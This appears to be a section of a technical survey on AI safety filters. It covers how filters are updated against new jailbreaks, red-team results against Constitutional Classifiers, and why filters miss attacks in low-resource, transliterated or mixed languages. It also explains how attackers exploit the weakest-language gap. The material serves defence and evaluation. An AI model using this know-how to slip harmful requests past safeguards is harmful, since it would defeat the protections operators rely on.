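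However, the update tests used only jailbreaks that AdaptiveGuard had correctly flagged. In real traffic, most of the unusual prompts may be harmless, and a filter that learned to treat them all as attacks would raise more false alarms on similar prompts. A person or another system therefore has to label the flagged prompts before the filter learns from them, which would take up some of the time that the automatic trigger saves.

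A trigger based on unusual text can also miss new harms in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, its trigger never fired for false territorial claims or for dangerous safety advice written in a confident, practical tone. Its F1 was 18.80 on the territorial claims and 70.05 on the safety advice, compared with about 99 on both for SESG's final version. The trigger fired for the gambling requests and the three jailbreak techniques, but flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still trained AdaptiveGuard on all of SESG's examples for these four threats. Its updates were sometimes faster than SESG's, but its F1 was always lower.

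### Storing attacks instead of retraining

A filter that can look up past attacks can be updated without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores known jailbreaks and compares each new prompt with the three most similar entries. If the match isn't close enough to block the prompt, a language model checks the prompt against summaries of attack strategies from research papers. Adding an entry takes effect at once and changes no weights, so it can't erase what the filter learned in earlier training.

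The system regularly searches the web for new jailbreak collections and papers to add to its store. When the input check misses an attack but a second check catches the model's answer, the system also saves the prompt there for future comparisons.

To test this second method alone, Chang and colleagues started with an empty store. The input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The check needed only a few stored examples to detect jailbreaks built on a fixed template, because those prompts closely resemble each other. It was much worse at detecting attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, because these vary more.

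The system can learn only from attacks that the input check misses and the answer check catches. Chang and colleagues ran the full system on jailbreaks that had obtained harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small chatbot model. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the answer check caught 15.9% of those misses. The system would therefore have stored nothing from about five in six of the attacks that got past the input check.

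No person reviews the new entries in the store. If the answer check raises a false alarm, the system may save a harmless prompt as an attack and then block others like it. An attacker could try to cause such errors deliberately. The researchers tried to confuse the input check directly, and it held up well, but they didn't try to corrupt the store.

GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Its input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, about 180 times as long as Reflex-Guard's 37.6 milliseconds, mostly because it waits for calls to an outside language model. Each check costs about $0.006, or about $6,000 for a million prompts. An operator could use such a system temporarily to block a new attack while retraining a faster filter.

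### Changing a written policy

Some guard models, such as Llama Guard, read the operator's rules along with the text, so an operator can respond to a new harm by writing a new rule. *PAM* (2025), which presents a method for training filters to follow an operator's policies, describes newer models that also give their reasoning. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers a similar approach with configurable policies, in a complete platform that companies can run privately.

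With such a guard, the operator can skip the data and retraining steps but still has to discover and confirm the threat, and should test the new rule for false alarms before release. The guard may also fail to apply the rule reliably, as image filters did in tests on unfamiliar categories. And a rule against gambling won't catch a disguised request that the guard doesn't recognize as being about gambling.

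*PAM* reports scores between 0.69 and 0.93 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on seven safety benchmarks, with an average of 0.81. These benchmarks cover established kinds of harm, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model applies a newly written rule. The model has 20 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as Sangfor's filter, and it has to process the policy with every text.

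Anthropic uses a written policy to generate training data for its filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this policy a "constitution". It lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes requests and answers for each item on the list, and other programs translate them, rephrase them and put them into the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then use this data to train one filter for prompts and another for answers. To cover a new threat, they edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain. They report that when they found weaknesses during development, they adapted the filters quickly, without collecting data by hand.

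The first prototype protected a model from questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. On a sample of these attempts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time without filters, 2% with the input filter and 0.5% with both. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it unusable in practice.

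Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds, and trained new filters for chemical weapons. In an automated test that included new kinds of jailbreak, the protected model blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without filters. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, about 19 more in the sample of 5,000 conversations, but rose more on questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

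The researchers also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter, in one case with 32 examples. Every prompted version let more attacks through, refused more ordinary requests and cost more than the trained filters. A model trained specifically to read policies might do better, but in this test retraining was worth the extra time.

### When retraining is not enough

Further testing found two kinds of attack that could get past Anthropic's filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls them reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Some of these attacks are hard to recognize from the prompt or the answer alone, so the researchers used an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. The existing input filter could do this without special training.

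The attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but two of these attacks reduced that to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse answers, although the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. A weakness counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the exchange classifier's lower rate could be due to chance.

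The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older filters. For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues put an activation probe in front of it. The probe needs little compute and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, so the system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. The same researchers measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older system, so the fall is much smaller than a comparison with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper would suggest.

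Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts, finding one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

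## Why filters trained mostly in English are weaker in other languages

The only threat that Sangfor's update system couldn't handle was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or labelled data for training models. This shortage of data also weakens filters. When Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, its developers warned that they couldn't guarantee adequate performance in other languages because all of its fine-tuning data and most of its pretraining data was in English. Developers have since trained several filters on ten or more languages, which narrows the gap for those languages but leaves thousands of others uncovered.

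### Few labelled attacks and less text of any kind

Most published examples of labelled attacks are in English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier safety benchmarks. Four cover only English, and the other four cover between 9 and 19 languages, while Africa alone has more than 2,000. The paper lists none of the eight as including an African language, although one, MultiJail, contains prompts in Swahili. Developers can't find out how weak a filter is in a language without a test in that language.

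*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), an Alibaba team's report on its own filter, says that research on filters has concentrated on languages such as English and Chinese. In early tests, the team found weaker performance in the language families that include Russian, Finnish, Arabic and Indonesian.

A filter can catch some attacks in a language for which it has no labelled examples. Most filters start from a model already trained on text in many languages, which represents similar meanings with similar numbers whatever the language. Weights learned from English attacks therefore also work, to some extent, on translations of those attacks. How well they work depends on how closely the model's representations of the two languages match, and the match between Yoruba and English will be poor if the model was trained on little Yoruba text.

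In the toy filter, let x now measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly the model represents a text as a demand to ignore its rules, with z = −2 + 3x as before. An English attack with x = 1 gets a probability of 0.73, so the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the model represents the same attack in Yoruba less clearly, with x = 0.4. Then z is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31, so the attack passes. The filter has learned a sensible rule, but x is too low for the rule to catch this attack.

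Models tend to represent languages in the same family more similarly, so English and Spanish examples probably help a filter more with Italian than with Hausa. The topic also matters. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models represented concepts of physical harm less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

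### How words are split into pieces

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The usual way to build the tokenizer's vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words such as "ignore" become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into smaller pieces.

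The Swahili word for "ignore" is "puuza", which a tokenizer might split into "pu" and "uza". The second piece is also a Swahili word, meaning "sell". The model's training data contains few examples from which it can learn that the two pieces together mean "ignore".

The problem can be worse in non-Latin scripts. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, but a Thai, Hindi or Amharic character takes three. A tokenizer that falls back on single bytes for rare characters could turn a five-character word into 15 tokens that have no meaning on their own.

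Text that splits into more tokens also reaches the filter's input limit sooner. A filter that reads 512 tokens at a time would fit about 390 words of English at 1.3 tokens per word, but only about 100 words of a language that needs 5 tokens per word. The operator then has to cut the text or check it in more sections, which takes longer and may separate the words that would reveal an attack.

### What translated training data misses

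Machine translation is the cheapest way to get labelled examples in other languages. The Alibaba team used a language model to translate an English safety dataset into 25 languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues note that other recent work on filters also relies heavily on machine translation.

A filter trained on a translated dataset learns how English-language requests look in another language. The translation contains little of the slang that speakers use and none of the harms that were missing from the original. For example, Abdullahi and colleagues used questions from an expert who wrote about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. An American dataset translated into Hausa or Igbo would be unlikely to include that example. Laws also differ. Sangfor's filter, for instance, has to block false territorial claims.

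In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise object that translation loses local expressions and that general lists of harms leave out local rules.

Translation can also damage the text. Abdullahi and colleagues translated English conversations, and the rules for judging them, into eleven African languages with Google Translate, then automatically scored the translations' quality from 0 to 100. The conversations averaged above 92 in ten of the languages. The rules scored much lower, averaging 42.6 in Igbo and 48.6 in Nyanja. In Tumbuka, both scored close to zero. The researchers dropped Tumbuka and discarded any item whose conversation or rules scored below 70, which left only 98 of the 388 Igbo test items.

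### Mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence, and many write Hindi, Arabic or Greek in Latin letters on their phones. A filter may have been trained on two languages but on few sentences that combine them. Hindi in Latin letters shares no characters with Hindi in its usual script, so the tokenizer produces completely different tokens. Spelling in Latin letters also isn't standardized, so one common word can turn into several rare ones.

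Zhao and colleagues tested eleven filters on two older sets of harmful prompts. MultiJail has 315 prompts, each in ten languages, while each of the 315 prompts in CSRT mixes languages. Nine of the eleven filters had a lower F1 on CSRT than on MultiJail. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 0.77 to 0.56 and gpt-oss-safeguard from 0.80 to 0.63. But PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages, rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.81.

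### When the main model understands more than its filter

A filter's weakness in a language matters only if the main model understands that language. If neither of them can follow a request, the attacker gets nothing useful. For an attack to work, the filter has to miss it, and the main model has to understand it and then answer instead of refusing:

success rate = miss rate × share understood × share answered

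Each share here applies to the attacks that got through the previous stage. The table uses invented figures for three languages.

| | Filter misses | Model understands | Model answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Language that only the main model knows well | 60% | 95% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Language that neither knows well | 95% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The risk is greatest when the main model understands a language that the filter handles poorly. This can easily happen, because the main model is usually much larger than its filter and has often learned more languages.

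Main models now understand some low-resource languages well. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, showed signs of not understanding in only 0.32% of its answers to harmful prompts in Javanese, and in none of its answers in nine other languages, including Swahili and Bengali. As main models learn more languages, there will be more languages that the main model understands but the filter does not, unless filters improve at the same rate.

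### The same prompts in seventeen languages

PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 texts, is good for measuring the gap because it contains translations of the same material in 17 languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports scores for a range of filters on the benchmark's prompts. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 100, and the average covers all 17 languages.

| Filter | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic | Average |
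|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 56.6 | 49.3 | 47.6 | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| NemotronGuard V2-8B | 82.6 | 62.4 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 57.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.8 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 76.8 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 88.9 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 89.8 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

All the filters in the report scored highest in English, but the size of the gap varied widely. Between English and Arabic, Qwen3Guard's score fell by 3.9 points, ShieldGemma's by 16.1 and WildGuard's by 36. A good English score doesn't guarantee a good score in other languages, since WildGuard and PolyGuard were almost level in English but more than 30 points apart in Arabic. PolyGuard has an advantage in this comparison because the same researchers created the filter and the benchmark.

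Some of the gap may come from the threshold and not from a failure to understand. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. The strict setting blocks the middle group, and the loose setting lets it through. *YuFeng-XGuard* also reports results for both settings on RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts in 28 languages:

| Qwen3Guard-8B on RTP-LX prompts | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 76.0 | 42.7 |
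| Strict | 86.1 | 88.7 |

The filter's F1 score for Arabic is 33 points below its score for English with the loose setting, but slightly above it with the strict one. The filter must therefore have put many of the toxic Arabic texts in the middle group, flagging them with less confidence than in English. An operator who chooses a threshold using English examples could miss such texts in other languages. But F1 doesn't measure how many more harmless Arabic texts the strict setting blocks, and an operator would need that figure before changing the threshold.

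### African languages against an English baseline

Most of the languages that Abdullahi and colleagues tested have much less digital text than Arabic or Japanese. The researchers started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, had written to provoke harmful answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot to follow in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot obeys the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. After translation and checking, the test had 2,307 items in ten African languages and 2,449 in English.

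The filter has to flag the conversations in which the chatbot breaks a rule. The test therefore measures how well the filter checks answers, but the same models also work as input filters and need the same knowledge of the language for that task. The table again shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
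| NeMoGuard-8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard-8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, general-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first five models normally judge by fixed categories, while the last three can apply any rules they are given. That explains much of the difference between the two groups in English, so the drops within each row are better evidence of the effect of language than the differences between rows.

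The scores in the last column are worse than they look, because about half of the conversations should contain a violation, and a filter that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of about 67. CultureGuard, which was designed for several languages and cultures, did no better than that. PolyGuard's score hardly changed between languages, but it was below 67 in all three tests. Qwen3Guard, which had the highest average of the six filters in the PolyGuardPrompts table, lost more than 20 points here. None of the models was trained on African examples of this kind.

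DeepSeek held up best, but with 671 billion parameters it is far too large for most operators to use as a filter. Larger models didn't always do better, and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 52.0, well below the smaller version. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that its safety training fitted it too closely to English. That can explain only part of the fall, because the general-purpose model of the same size and family also did badly, scoring 64.6 compared with 75.4 for its smaller version.

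Error rates also varied among the African languages. With English rules, a subset of the models misjudged 19% of the conversations in Swahili and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo which has much less digital text than Swahili.

Translation errors probably account for some of the gap. Native speakers checked translations in only four languages, 20 items in each, and the researchers applied the resulting quality cut-off to all the others. Some languages also have few items, with only 39 in Nyanja.

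### Local rules in thirteen language settings

Zhao and colleagues collected 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries and regions and used GPT-5 to extract rules from each in its original language. Language models then wrote harmful and harmless requests for each rule in that same language, without translation. The requests are in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

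The rule-breaking requests come in three levels of difficulty. Plain requests break a rule openly. Disguised requests express the same aim in the language of local offices and professional reports. For the third level, the researchers took the disguised requests and added text optimised to get past filters. The harmless requests mention the same dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose. Five language models labelled every request, and the researchers kept only those to which at least four models gave the same label. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

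The table shows seven of the eleven filters that Zhao and colleagues compared with their own.

| Filter | Plain: detected | Plain: false alarms | Disguised: detected | Disguised: false alarms | With added attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% | 43% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% | 8% |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 16% | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 46% | 46% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
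| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% | 19% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The small Llama Guard 3 model flagged harmful and harmless requests about equally often, so its verdicts were no better than chance. Most of the other filters raised few false alarms on the disguised requests only because they flagged hardly anything. Gpt-oss-safeguard did far better, but it was the only one of the eleven filters that received the relevant rule with each text.

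These figures don't show how much of the weakness comes from language. Zhao and colleagues report the eleven filters' results for all the languages together, with no separate score for English. Some of the rules also concern the duties of companies that develop AI, which ordinary moderation filters aren't designed to enforce. A filter trained mostly in English might have done almost as badly on English requests.

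Results for BabelGuard, the researchers' own filter, suggest that unfamiliar rules are a large part of the problem. They trained it on examples from all 13 settings, and its F1 on disguised requests was similar across them, ranging from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with 0.92 in English. But an early version trained without a tenth of the rules detected only 72% of the disguised requests that broke those rules, even when its input included the relevant rule. The final version detected 97% of the disguised requests in the full test. *BABELSAFE*, which includes no low-resource languages, is therefore better evidence that filters miss local harms than that they fail to understand Dutch or Korean.

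### Languages that hosted filters document

Many operators rent a hosted filter, which an outside provider runs and the application calls over a network. The providers publish which languages they have tested. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists them in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft lists eight languages both on its product page and in *Prompt Shields*, the documentation for its filter against jailbreaks and injections. Google's list is in a June 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, and later updates may have extended it.

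| Hosted filter | Languages in which the provider trained, tuned or tested it | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | Tuned and tested in 17: Arabic, Chinese (Simplified), Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish, Vietnamese | Tested but not tuned for 67 more entries; "ineffective" in the rest |
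| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | Tuned and tested in 3: English, French, Spanish | "Ineffective" |
| Microsoft Content Safety and Prompt Shields | Trained and tested in 8: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | May work, but quality can vary |
| Google Model Armor | Tested in 9: the same 8 and Korean | May work, but quality can vary |

The AWS row covers harmful content and prompt attacks. Its 84 entries include some languages twice, in different scripts. AWS has tested the filter in Russian, Turkish and Indonesian, among other languages, but has not tuned it for them. Of the ten African languages in *UbuntuGuard*, only Swahili is on the list. Hausa, Igbo, Xhosa, Zulu and Hindi in Latin letters are instead on a separate list for "denied topics", a feature that blocks subjects an operator has described. An operator who sees one of these languages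 in the documentation could easily assume that the filter also checks it for jailbreaks.

Language coverage this wide is recent. AWS announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024) and for up to 60 languages six months later (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

Providers can advertise filters for many more languages than they have tested. Microsoft's product page *Azure AI Content Safety* lists support for more than 100 languages, but Microsoft has specifically trained and tested the models in only eight.

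Language coverage can also depend on settings. For customers in Tokyo who require their data to stay in the region, Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists the injection filter but no multi-language detection. The AWS tier with wider language coverage relies on processing in more than one region, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record that, until a change in 2026, Google's filter skipped a request if the language it detected differed from the one the operator had specified, which presumably left the text unscreened.

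A list of supported languages doesn't show how well a filter works in each one. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), HKU SPACE's copy of an AWS announcement, gives one set of figures from AWS's own tests. For harmful content in the 14 most common languages, the Standard tier had a detection rate of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts that the filter passes, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%. They don't show which of the 14 languages had the worst results.

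### Why an average hides the weakest language

Suppose a filter detects 90% of attacks in sixteen languages and 50% in a seventeenth. Its average is

(16 × 90% + 50%) ÷ 17 = 87.6%

A buyer who saw only this figure would think the filter slightly worse than one with a 90% detection rate in every language. If the provider weighted the average by traffic, and the weak language made up 1% of that traffic, the average would fall only from 90% to 89.6%.

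Such averages describe what happens if attackers use each language in the same proportion as the test or the traffic. But attackers can choose any language, even one they don't speak, because translation tools are free. Once they find the weak language, the filter misses half of their attempts. If each attempt costs $2, finding one that passes costs $4 on average in the weak language and $20 in any other. The lowest score is therefore the most useful one for an operator worried about determined attackers.

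On the RTP-LX prompts, WildGuard-7B has an F1 of 88.8 in English and 20.5 in Arabic, so its average F1 of 50.8 is a poor guide to its performance in either language.

The lowest score is informative only if each language was tested on enough attacks, because some language will always come last by chance. If a filter's true detection rate were 90% in all seventeen languages and each was tested on 100 attacks, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 84% or 85%. A result of 50% is far below that, but 83% might be due to chance.

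### Main models that refuse less often in English

Zhang and colleagues found that some main models give unsafe answers more often in English than in low-resource languages, the opposite of the usual expectation. They sent the MultiJail prompts to models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) in ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded for safety. The pattern appeared in 22 of the 61 configurations they tested.

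The study measured how often the main models refused and didn't test separate input filters, so it doesn't contradict the results for ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. But it shows that safety doesn't have to be weaker outside English.

A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. Most models appear four times among the 61 configurations, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer separate models. The 22 consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. The effect must be small for DeepSeek, which gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

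Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed signs that it refused because it didn't understand the question. After correcting for this, Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in each low-resource language. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were less safe in English, with eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT than on the first benchmark. Whether a model is less safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

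To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. In simplified form, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = ability − (prompt difficulty + language difficulty + specific gap)

The specific gap is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else. For a model with an ability of 1 and a prompt with a difficulty of −2, d is 3 in English and the response is safe about 95% of the time. If another language adds 0.5 for its general difficulty and 1 for the specific gap, d falls to 1.5 and the figure is 82%. (The full version also allows each model to be better or worse in particular languages, and some prompts to be more informative than others.)

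The largest specific gaps were mostly in low-resource languages and in physical harms such as theft and weapons, which fits the earlier research on how concepts line up across languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Poor translation may therefore matter less than the other causes in a carefully prepared dataset. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same prompt more often got a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on another. Testing each prompt only once can therefore easily miss unsafe answers.

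A model may give fewer unsafe answers in another language than in English, but a weaker filter in that language can cancel out this advantage. Suppose an operator screens Grok's prompts with a filter that misses 10% of harmful prompts in English and 30% in Bengali, and that Grok is as likely to answer the harmful prompts that get through as any others. At Grok's measured rates, 2.2% of all harmful prompts would then get an unsafe answer in English and 3.7% in Bengali.

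## Ways to extend a filter to more languages

An operator with a good English filter can translate every prompt into English before filtering it. A developer can instead train the filter on examples in other languages, which takes more work beforehand but avoids translating each prompt. Most of these examples are also translations, so both approaches depend on how well the translation preserves harmful meaning.

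### Translating each prompt first

Translate-then-classify has four steps:

1. A language detector identifies the prompt's language.
2. If the language isn't English, a translator turns the prompt into English.
3. The filter scores the English text.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the main model receives the original prompt.

A short prompt contains little text for the language detector to use, and no single label is correct for a prompt that mixes languages. If the detector mistakes Hindi in Latin letters for English, the filter gets untranslated Hindi.

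Translation may also remove whatever made the prompt harmful, while the main model still receives the original. Language models tend to replace slang with more standard language when they translate, and some refuse to translate harmful text at all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used language models to translate training data for a multilingual input filter out of English. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and one refusal, in Swahili, ended up in the data labelled as harmless. In a live system, an English filter would probably pass such a refusal as harmless, and the original prompt would reach the main model.

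If the filter catches nothing after an earlier step has failed, the detection rate is a product:

detection rate = share identified correctly × share translated faithfully × detection rate in English

With invented rates of 95%, 90% and 90%, the result is 77%. Translation would then improve on a filter that catches 60% of attacks in the original language, but not on one that catches 85%.

Few published studies compare the two approaches. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), which presents a filter for 100 languages, includes a small comparison. It uses IndicSafe, a set of prompts in South Asian languages that reflect local norms, and an English version of that set. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

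| Filter | Original languages | English version |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller model | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST, larger model | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WalledGuard, English only | Not tested | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard, larger model | Not tested | 91.4 |

Translation raised CREST's score by about 3 points. WalledGuard, an English-only filter, scored higher on the English version than CREST did on the originals. However, the English texts come from the dataset itself and may be better than a live translator would produce.

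Whether it helps to translate Russian prompts into English depends on the filter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested its own filter and 14 others on the same 4,417 attacks in Russian and in English. Nine of the other 14 caught more attacks in Russian. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 90% in Russian and 83% in English, so translation could make it worse. Translation would help Llama Guard 4, which caught 53% in Russian and 66% in English. However, the set has no harmless prompts, so some filters may just be more likely to flag any Russian text.

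Translation also adds delay, because a language model writes its translation one token at a time. The median translation in HaloGuard's data was 51 tokens long and the longest was 553. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per token, these translations would take about 0.5 and 5.5 seconds. By comparison, Oblakov and colleagues' filter outputs a single token and takes 14.3 milliseconds.

If another company hosts the translator, that company also receives the user's text, and an outage at that company can stop the check. An operator can avoid this by running an open translation model on its own. The two translation models that PolyGuard's developers used for their training data have 3.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which makes them larger than many filters.

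### Training on translated examples

PolyGuard is a family of filters trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*). The researchers started with WildGuardMix, an English dataset of prompts and chatbot answers. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the texts by category of harm. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers used the dataset's existing labels and a larger Llama model to decide. Two other models then translated the texts, and each translation kept the label of its English original. This produced 1.47 million of the training examples.

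The other 0.43 million are real conversations between people and chatbots, from two public collections. Only GPT-4o labelled these, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on multilingual text. Sex crimes and sexual content are the most common harms in the real conversations, while non-violent crime and hate are the most common in the translated part. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the conversations made the filters more robust across different kinds of test data.

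The languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. Adding another language means translating the dataset again and retraining the filter, but the operator then pays nothing extra for each prompt.

On PolyGuardPrompts, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 and the half-billion version 83.8. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which reused the training data, checked all 29,325 test items and found none of them in it, so the filters can't have memorized the test. But the test consists of translations from another part of WildGuardMix, so it closely resembles the training data.

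Other tests gave mixed results. On MultiJail, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 was 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages. On XSafety, its F1 was 72.1 in English but only 35.3 in the other languages. No filter in that comparison scored above 42 on the non-English part of XSafety with the same labels, so the labels or the prompts may partly explain the low scores.

### Transfer between related languages

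CREST needs training data in only 13 languages. It builds on XLM-R, an encoder already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 and used XLM-R to turn each translation into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language to get one point per language, then sorted the points into eight groups using k-means. This method assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

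From each group, they picked one or two languages with plenty of digital text: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They translated an English safety dataset with 30,000 training examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to classify the texts. The table shows the larger CREST model's average F1 on six safety datasets, which were machine-translated for every language except English.

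| Language | In the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 86.3 |
| German | Yes | 85.7 |
| Spanish | Yes | 85.6 |
| French | No | 86.1 |
| Portuguese | No | 85.3 |
| Eleven low-resource languages, average | No | 84.8 |
| Javanese, highest of the eleven | No | 86.3 |
| Icelandic, lowest of the eleven | No | 82.6 |

The scores barely fall in languages without labelled examples. However, XLM-R had already been trained on ordinary text in all of these languages, so the result doesn't extend to languages outside the 100 in its training data, such as Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu.

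The grouping seems to matter less than this earlier learning. Bansal and Mishra trained one filter only on Hindi and another only on Chinese. In six languages from Hindi's group, the Hindi filter averaged 86.3 and the Chinese filter 82.7. In six from Chinese's group, the Chinese filter led by only 0.8 points. A filter trained on both languages scored higher than either of these in both groups.

The choice of training language within a group can matter more. Across 15 languages in the Hindi group, a filter trained on Hindi averaged 85.6, while one trained on Sindhi, which has much less digital text, averaged 78.0. Even on Sindhi prompts, the filter trained on Sindhi (85.6) did no better than the one trained on Hindi (86.1).

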